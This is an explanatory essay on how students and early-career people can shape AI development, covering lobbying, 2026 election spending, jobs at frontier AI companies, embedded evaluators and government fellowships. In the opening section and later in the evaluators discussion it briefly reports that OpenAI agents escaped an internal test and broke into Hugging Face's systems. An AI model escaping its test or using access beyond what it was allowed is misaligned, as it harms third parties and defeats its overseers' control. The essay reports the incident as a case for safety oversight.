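# How students and early-career people can influence the direction of AI development

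## Who makes the decisions about AI, and what money buys

A small number of people decide how artificial intelligence (AI) develops. A handful of firms known as frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Investors fund the work, and governments set what rules there are.

Many people outside this circle want more caution from it. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), lists fears of mass unemployment, rising electricity prices and threats to human existence. Events have added to those fears. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing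 each step, escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Proposed remedies range from modest rules to a complete halt.

Students who share these worries have no position of authority from which to act on them, and neither do most early-career people, meaning those in roughly their first ten years of work without a senior post. What they can hope to change depends on who makes the decisions and who is already trying to influence those decision-makers.

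### The power holders

A power holder is a person or body whose decisions change which AI systems companies build and release, who pays for them, or what the law permits. There are five main kinds.

- Company leaders decide what goes on sale and when, and a board of directors can overrule or dismiss them. OpenAI put advertising into ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called that an undesirable last resort, as the Russian technology site iXBT recalls in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).
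- Investors decide whether a company that loses money can keep going. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors were nonetheless completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, on the same site's account.
- Legislators decide whether a proposal becomes law. Members of the current US Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, by a count that POGO cites, and Congress had still imposed no rules on the technology when The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* took stock in September 2026. Much of a legislator's work passes through staffers, the employees who handle meetings, research and draft law.
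- Executive agencies decide whom to investigate and which companies get government contracts. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection in the United States, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy.
- Courts decide who pays when a product does harm. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports that OpenAI has lobbied for legal immunity in cases where AI causes mass killing. Immunity would take those cases out of the courts' hands.

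Influencing any of these people takes four steps. The first is access, which means getting a hearing from a power holder or their staff. Next, the matter has to reach the agenda, so that the power holder treats it as something to decide. Then the decision has to change, and finally someone has to carry it out.

An effort can do very well at access and get no changed decision. ControlAI is an advocacy group that wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts. By May 2026, according to lgonza (2026) and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures had signed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The subject had reached the agenda too: the House of Lords held two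 debates, and a group of MPs proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment, and no law had changed. (Both writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.)

Well-connected people can also be heard without getting a decision. In September 2026 Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI all called for more government oversight. Senators discussed it, but President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and the House of Representatives was about to leave Washington until after the elections. Even when a decision does change, it may be reversed before anyone can fully carry it out. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office.

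Two more terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A complaint has more influence when the person making it could plausibly leave, but if the people who care most leave first, the complaining stops.

People used both voice and exit in 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given it $25 million and planned to give the same again. Many OpenAI employees used voice by objecting, and he dropped the second donation. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the fund's only named Democratic donor, chose exit and made it known that he would not give again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm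 Fight* reports both cases. Students don't have a job at OpenAI to quit or a donation to withhold, but they can decide not to apply there, and they can vote.

### Lobbyists and ministers' diaries

Companies pay lobbyists to argue their case to officials, and US law requires regular disclosure of who the lobbyists are and what they cost. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for transparency in politics, counted 324 federal lobbyists working in the second quarter of 2026 for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI. That is about three lobbyists for every five of the 535 voting members of Congress. The same six companies had 307 a quarter earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

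Several of these firms also have large businesses outside AI, and their lobbyists work on those too, so the count only loosely measures AI lobbying. Counting lobbyists by subject gives a larger number. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues.

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it spent $2.11 million, Nvidia spent $2.15 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million. POGO puts the three companies' combined spending for that quarter at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year before. Their filings add up to only $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying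 as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

These sums are trivial for the companies. OpenAI spent about 15 cents on lobbying for every thousand dollars of its revenue that quarter. It could spend ten times as much and its investors would hardly notice, so raising money to outspend it is not a realistic plan.

It is less clear what the spending buys. Some of the companies favour more oversight, as POGO points out, and in the 2026 elections the side that wanted stricter rules had plenty of money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The companies also lobby on a wider range of subjects than his remark suggests. Anthropic's filing covers export controls and a children's online safety bill, among other things, and OpenAI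 lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its own models.

The record does show that lobbyists get access to policymakers. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A disclosure form can't show whether these meetings changed any decision. The field experiments on donors' access, discussed later, are better evidence of how money affects whom politicians meet.

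For Britain there is a count of the meetings themselves. lgonza and the co-author went through ministers' published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and found at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, or about 90 percent of the total. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than everyone outside the industry put together. ControlAI had none. (The post gives the department's meetings as 314 in one place and 350 in another. The figures fit the ratio if 314 is the industry's share and 350 the whole.)

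As the two writers say, ministers would meet these companies under any government, since hearing from industry is part of the job. The records also leave out special advisers and informal contact. Still, a minister who hears from nine people in the industry for every one outside it may come to share the industry's idea of what is normal, even if no one has lobbied improperly.

### The 2026 midterm elections

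The industry tried to go beyond access by spending on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, with one arm for each party. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The network supports a single national rulebook for AI that would override state laws. Besides Brockman and his wife, its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

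In August 2026 Common Dreams put Leading the Future's projected spending on the midterms at $200 million. The group spent far less, at least $54 million by NDTV Profit's count. The projection may originally have covered two committees, because García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes of up to $200 million across two super PACs. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

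The main group on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and says it spent more than $63 million. It is also funded largely by tech money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. A newer pro-regulation committee, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against two candidates, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The totals vary by source. The two big networks' figures add up to about $117 million, while the tracker that Sataua uses shows $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

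Sataua gives these figures for the races that drew most notice:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary (June) | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
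| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI, and his defeat was the clearest result of Leading the Future's spending. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the fight set off the protest inside OpenAI that cost the fund Brockman's second $25 million.

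Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still open, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show what money can do. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

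The defeats are weak evidence as well. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that a president's party usually loses seats at the midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans lost in many places where AI money played no part. In South Carolina, though, the money seems to have hurt Graham. The spending in the final weeks came from a committee that favours data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and her opponent began calling her "Data Center Darline". In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports.

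Politicians do not always side with the funds that helped elect them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the fund's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Public First may have gained more reliable allies, since its winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who already favoured regulation and helped design two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

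Even after these results, opponents of regulation still have the advantage that blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the vote that it would need 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can stop it at any of these steps, and a little access to a few lawmakers may be enough to do so.

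### Five views on what to do

People who want more caution disagree about where a newcomer without money should push.

Some people recommend joining a frontier AI company, because those who build and release the models have the most direct say over them. Others recommend mastering a subject that officials need help with and advising government on it. Campaigners like García Martínez think anyone who can explain the problem should take it straight to lawmakers and ask them for a public commitment. Organisers want to make AI an issue that politicians are afraid to get wrong, as the students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 were trying to do. Others look to the people who do the companies' work, who can bargain together over what they build or refuse to build it.

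## The case for joining an AI company

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out at length the case for working among the people who build AI models. 80,000 Hours gives free career advice and counts an AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. It last revised the review substantially in August 2024, so some of the remarks about particular companies are out of date.

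Its verdict is "it's complicated". It argues that a job at a frontier AI company is the most useful thing some readers could do, but that some of these jobs could do extreme harm. The advice therefore depends on the job and the person.

### Which jobs, and on what conditions

80,000 Hours recommends four kinds of work. One is technical safety research, which includes alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Another is research and advocacy on how companies and governments should control AI. A third is writing the company's own rules for releasing models safely. The fourth is information security, above all protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model.

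Most jobs at these companies involve building more powerful models, selling them, raising money or running the office, and their main effect is to make the company succeed faster. The organisation advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to win. Its rule of thumb is to avoid any work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions.

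Even a recommended job comes with conditions. Applicants should already understand the risks well, and money and social pressure should sway them less than they sway most people. They should keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. They should also be able to afford to leave, since the pay is high and often rewards staying.

(The review discloses a family connection. Holden Karnofsky, whose article it recommends on what AI companies can do to reduce risks, co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

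80,000 Hours based this advice partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts, one of which it wrote up as *Anonymous advice*. For that survey, it asked 22 people whom it knew to hold a range of views whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities (that is, make models better at particular skills). Eleven replied. In a rough sorting of the replies, four lean towards taking such jobs, four lean against, and three say it depends on the details.

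One respondent in favour thought that a junior employee's learning probably does more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. Another pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds a six-thousandth to the total. A respondent against stressed that talent in the field is extremely concentrated, with the best researchers and engineers single-handedly accounting for large amounts of progress. Another saw no plan at all for stopping general AI from destroying the world, and told readers not to work in the field if their work would contribute to that. For students, one respondent wrote that very few student projects end up mattering, so a student should probably choose the one that teaches the most.

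The people 80,000 Hours thought best informed disagreed about basic matters, such as whether one more engineer makes any difference. Eleven opinions from a hand-picked list aren't enough to settle which side is right.

### How a job inside is supposed to help

The most direct benefit is better safety research. An employee can study models before their release, with more computing power and stronger colleagues than most outsiders have. Someone in their management chain can also put their findings to use, whereas an outsider has to publish and hope that the company's staff read the paper. The Hugging Face break-in shows why early access matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. (Apollo tests models for signs that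 they are deceiving their developers, and it wants this kind of access.) The advantage is smaller for work that doesn't need the newest model. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if nobody can trust it, and the companies later took up the idea.

Employees also write the rules a company sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which requires extra safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks over the following year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. It also guesses that securing powerful systems against theft does good no matter how responsible the company is, but that a job in communications might not.

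Cautious employees can also object to a company's decisions, and each new colleague who agrees with them makes the objection harder to ignore. But even people who favor joining AI companies don't expect much from a first-year employee's objections. 80,000 Hours treats this kind of influence as a bonus that shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job, and respondents in its survey were even more doubtful about junior staff. One would support taking a capabilities job to lobby colleagues only if the post was very senior. Another advised spending at least 95 percent of working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. A later section examines whether insiders have changed their companies.

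A recruit may have more influence before accepting a job than after. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top". The evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in presenting a job at his company as a way of improving the others. The method is also available only to candidates with at least two offers.

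The last benefit is career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation a person gains from a job. 80,000 Hours thinks it can matter more than direct results at the start of a career, because junior people achieve less directly and have more years to use what they learn. Critics reply that anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier AI company could already do good research elsewhere, and that busy companies offer little mentoring. The job can also limit a person's later options. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire a former employee who still owns shares in the company.

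### Replaceability, with numbers

These benefits count for less if someone else would have taken the job and done much the same. Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would have done in the same job. People use it both to excuse a harmful job ("someone else would do it anyway") and to play down a useful one.

A small calculation shows when it matters. Call the person with the offer the applicant and the next in line the runner-up, and let *p* be the chance that the company would have filled the post anyway. Benefit is risk reduced, and harm is risk added by speeding development up. Then:

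net effect = (applicant's benefit − *p* × runner-up's benefit) − (applicant's harm − *p* × runner-up's harm)

All the numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Post | *p* | Benefit: applicant / runner-up | Harm: applicant / runner-up | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 100% | 10 / 8 | 3 / 2.4 | +1.4 |
| Safety research | 50% | 10 / 8 | 3 / 2.4 | +4.2 |
| Safety research that mainly helps the company scale up | 100% | 10 / 8 | 12 / 9.6 | −0.4 |
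| Safety research that mainly helps the company scale up | 50% | 10 / 8 | 12 / 9.6 | −1.2 |
| Building stronger models | 100% | 1 / 0 | 10 / 10 | +1 |
| Building stronger models | 80% | 1 / 0 | 10 / 10 | −1 |

In the first row, the applicant does 10 units of good and 3 of harm, while the runner-up would have done 8 and 2.4. Hiring the applicant therefore adds 2 units of good and 0.6 of harm, a net gain of 1.4, compared with 7 if the runner-up is ignored.

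"Someone else would do it anyway" is a poor defence of a harmful job. Taking a job building stronger models does more good than harm only if the company would very likely have hired someone just as good instead. With these numbers, the chance of that has to be above 90 percent, so a 10 percent chance that the post would have stayed empty cancels the gain. Being 10 percent more productive than the runner-up also cancels it, because the extra work adds to the harm. 80,000 Hours thinks both conditions are common. A job offer is some evidence that a person will do the work better than the next candidate, and the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent.

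If harm rises in proportion to the amount of safety research done, *p* changes the size of a safety researcher's net effect but not whether it is positive or negative. That depends only on how much harm comes with each unit of benefit. If each unit of benefit brings 0.3 units of harm, the job is worth taking whatever *p* is. If it brings 1.2 units, the job isn't worth taking, and a better researcher would do more net harm.

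The formula leaves out what the applicant would have done instead. Suppose they could do 3 units of good in an outside post that would otherwise stay empty. The company job is then the worse choice at +1.4 and the better one at +4.2, so *p* matters after all. 80,000 Hours describes the safety posts as very hard to fill, while people who have weighed up such offers report far more applicants than places. Both can be true if few applicants have the skills. For junior posts, which ask for less experience, the runner-up is probably close behind. (The runner-up might also take the outside post, which would cancel part of the loss.)

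80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight because it is usually too hard to model. It also argues that people who believe a piece of work is harmful have a good moral reason not to do it, even if someone else will.

### Whether safety work helps the companies scale

The strongest opponents of joining believe that safety work at a frontier AI company does more harm than good, which puts them in the table's middle rows. They argue that competition pushes the companies to build more capable models quickly, and that safety researchers help with this even if they don't intend to, because some of their work improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Engineers can even use a test for dangerous abilities as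 a score to improve.

Safety work can also serve as an excuse to keep building AI, which critics call safetywashing. A company with a respected safety team can assure officials, customers and recruits that someone is dealing with the danger. No company has shown how to control a system smarter than the people who made it, so on this view safety teams help companies get closer to building such a system without making it safe. The argument applies even to sincere researchers, because their sincerity and talent make the company's assurances more convincing.

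One respondent in the survey used invented numbers to explain why lost time would matter. Suppose humanity can survive for 5 years after inventing general AI before someone destroys everything with it, and a certain safety problem takes 20 years to solve without such a system to study but 10 years with one. If the work divides evenly, people can do only half of it in those 5 years. They must do the other half before general AI arrives, which takes 10 years, so anything that brings general AI forward takes away time they can't make up later.

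Defenders of safety work accept part of this. 80,000 Hours agrees that reinforcement learning from human feedback has arguably sped the field up, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though people dispute which research does. In support of this view, a survey respondent argued that teaching an existing model to follow instructions doesn't much improve its underlying understanding of the world, which many researchers think is the source of the danger. That is a fair point about the model itself, but a more useful model also earns more money, which funds the development of the next one.

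Another reply is that delay is also risky. If researchers hold back while the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing, AI could later advance in a sudden jump, leaving less time to adapt. OpenAI has made a similar argument for developing and releasing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours notes that Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures is hard to reconcile with this argument, because such ventures add to the stock of chips.

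Amodei replies that a careful company improves the whole industry, since others can adopt the safety methods it publishes. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". By September 2026 he was calling on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, arguing that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. But the head of a frontier AI company now agrees with the critics that speed is itself dangerous, which makes it harder to treat the harm of joining one as negligible.

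Nobody has measured how much harm comes with a given amount of safety work, and it surely differs between roles. The objection is strongest against work that makes models easier to sell and weakest against information security. Applicants can at least ask what the company would stop doing if their research turned up bad news. If the answer is nothing, the work may serve mainly as an excuse.

### The dispute over job advertisements

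80,000 Hours also runs a job board that lists jobs at AI companies. Critics find it strange to warn people that AI could kill everyone and then point them towards well-paid jobs at the firms building it. In July 2024, one critic called on the organisation to remove OpenAI from the job board.

Its staff answer that they don't list capabilities jobs at frontier AI companies, only jobs they think can contribute to safety. They also say they would never list a job they thought was harmful on balance in the hope that a careful person would do less damage in it than a careless one. They think asking a stranger to take such a job would be too morally fraught.

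That answer addresses only the complaint that applicants will assume a job does good because it is advertised on a site about doing good. It won't satisfy people who think controlling superintelligence is impossible, because they see every safety job at these companies as safetywashing, however well the listings are screened. A more practical worry is that, according to the review itself, companies have suggested that applicants for risk-reducing posts try out for other roles. The board has no control over which job an applicant ends up with, even if it screens the jobs it advertises.

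### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, a middle option has been to work inside a company for somebody else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, although the evaluators have only an agreement with the company and lack bank supervisors' legal authority. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

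Anthropic was the first AI company to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had desks and equipment at the company. They could use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, but had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval before they publish.

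METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Outsiders know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but otherwise they have to trust METR.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to some internal material, including source code and training data. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees,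 and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

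The evaluators are still paid by their own organisations, most of which are nonprofits, but it is less settled who funds those organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds the work of one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and has discussed trials that nonprofits would fund themselves. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

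Working as an evaluator partly answers the objection that company safety work has little value. Evaluators don't build the models, and they can publish findings the company would rather not hear. But a company can use its evaluators as an excuse just as easily as it can use its safety team. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Some of the work also looks like ordinary help with the product. For example, the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

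Few early-career people are likely to get these posts soon. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each, and Apollo's term is four months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, so anyone who plans to work at Anthropic first and evaluate it later would have to give up their shares.

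A newcomer is more likely to start in a junior job at an evaluator's own office, building tests and analysing results for colleagues who go into the AI companies. 80,000 Hours lists METR and Apollo among its alternatives to the companies, and thinks such places often provide good career capital too. The number of these jobs will depend on who pays for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need "a viable business model" (republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

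## The case for building expertise and advising government

The main argument for a career in advising government is that many of the people who write rules for AI know little about how it works, and some of them will take help from a newcomer who does. An official drafting a rule has to decide which models it covers, what a company must test for, and how an inspector would detect cheating. Lobbyists readily answer these questions. Other people with technical knowledge could too, but the official has to trust them first, and people mostly earn that trust by working in or near the official's office.

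Legislators and their staff admit to the shortage of expertise. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media", and recalls 2018 hearings that exposed how little lawmakers knew about it. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that Travis Moore, who spent six years on the staff of a House Democrat, found himself "increasingly underwater" when technology came up. He later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that pays technologists to work in congressional offices. Offices also ask for more experts than they get. Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026) counts 36 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) for about 90 openings.

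Knowledge alone gives people little influence, though. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She told Roll Call that party leadership, committee seats and length of service "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas". If she is right, an expert's influence depends heavily on whose office they work in.

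### Research programmes

Most newcomers start in a programme that teaches them to do research. MATS pairs people new to technical AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, does something similar for policy. Its Washington fellowship ran from 8 June to 28 August 2026 and paid $21,000, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. Only people who already had the right to work in the United States could apply.

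Students can also start with smaller steps. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* describes summer policy placements for Stanford students who have taken technical courses, with 12 in a recent cohort, and a separate track for undergraduates. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 for part-time work between September 2026 and February 2027. Each fellow takes one policy idea and tries to get decision-makers to act on it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit best known for its placements in government, also runs a remote career programme from September to May. Final-year undergraduates can apply, and La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) suggests it may cover a few months of internship.

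A newcomer can leave these programmes with a piece of writing and a senior person who will vouch for them, both of which help with later applications. TechCongress, for example, asks applicants for a policy memo and two references. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* asks them not to send their published papers, because staff wouldn't have time to read them all. A student who wants to work in a legislature should probably practise writing policy memos.

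### Placements in Congress and the agencies

Horizon's fellows do ten weeks of part-time training from home. They then match with a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, and work there full time for one or two years. The host decides what the fellow works on. Horizon pays the salary, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do for people working in government.

TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks taking classes on how bills move, how to write a memo and how committees investigate, and visiting companies and campaign groups. They spend the next three weeks interviewing with offices that might take them. Once placed, they read bills, meet interest groups, prepare hearings and brief members. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* also lists writing legislation among their duties.

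The Horizon terms below come from notices that Binghamton University (*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026) and Rutgers University posted for their students. TechCongress' stipend is the 2026 rate in its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

| Placement | Who can apply | Pay | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | Usually under three years of full-time work and no PhD; students welcome | From $78,000 a year | Closed in August 2026, for posts starting in 2027 |
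| Horizon, fellow | Usually three or more years of work, or a PhD | Higher, depending on experience | As above |
| TechCongress, early-career fellow | Two to six years' experience, counting graduate study; US citizens, with a narrow exception | $6,125 a month for about ten months | 2027 round closed; next opens in summer 2027 |

These routes offer new college graduates few ways into Congress. TechCongress doesn't accept them, and internships don't count towards the two years of experience it requires. Horizon does accept them, but it now places junior fellows only at think tanks. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* reports that Charlie Mlcek, a 2025 graduate, went straight to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as the first person to receive Horizon's congressional fellowship directly from undergraduate study. Under Horizon's newer rules, he would probably have started at a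 think tank.

AAAS draws on more senior people. In 2023 it recruited a special group of six AI specialists, five of whom had doctorates. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reports that they went to work for five senators and the Senate Banking Committee.

Fellowships that place people in government are small. TechCongress (2025) reported placing 14 fellows that year. It hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 but ended up with 16.

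### Government posts, consultations and briefings

A few governments now employ their own AI specialists. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Both pay their technical staff with public money, so the jobs don't depend on a charity or company. The Commission can demand information from AI companies and fine them, which evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do. The UK institute relies on the companies' cooperation. These jobs mostly suit people who can already build and test models, and the Commission generally hires EU citizens.

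In the United States, similar openings have been temporary. TechCongress announced a 12-month fellowship for AI safety roles in executive agencies, but described it as a one-time programme.

Anyone, employed or not, may answer a public consultation, in which an agency publishes a list of questions and a deadline. Responses are unpaid. By Wagstaff's count, the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan but 350 on its plan for AI research and development. A response has the best chance of influencing officials when it tells them something they didn't know and someone has time to read it, because they don't count comments like votes. Students' time is therefore probably better spent on consultations that attract fewer comments. Wagstaff also recommends writing a one-page policy brief and, if possible, delivering it in person.

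Each year Sense about Science, a British charity, brings researchers into Parliament for Evidence Week. In 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative briefed members of both Houses and their staff on how Britain could secure "sovereign" access to frontier AI. Wymes (2026) says in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* that the team spent months choosing its recommendations, putting technical ideas into plain language, and cutting the script to under five minutes.

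Few visitors let the team follow its plan. Six briefings ran at once in a room off Westminster Hall, and visitors wandered between them. Some knew the field well, while others were new to the basic concepts. One visitor wanted to talk about national security and the next about skills or economic growth. When one meeting moved online at short notice, two of the team took it in the Westminster Hall café. The two professors leading the group had brought three research affiliates, more than they first thought necessary, and needed all of them to cover overlapping bookings and different specialisms.

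The team came away with contact details and invitations to keep talking, and Wymes claims no more than that access. Her account suggests that junior researchers can be useful on such a team if they can set aside prepared remarks and answer the questions they are asked. Public money paid for the meetings, through a fund run by Research England. Other groups get meetings by writing to lawmakers cold, without an organiser to arrange them.

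### What became of past fellows

The fellowship programmes report high placement rates for their alumni. Horizon says that over 90 percent go on to jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's notice, which doesn't give the number of alumni. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, Founders Pledge put the share at 100 percent of those who had finished by then, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

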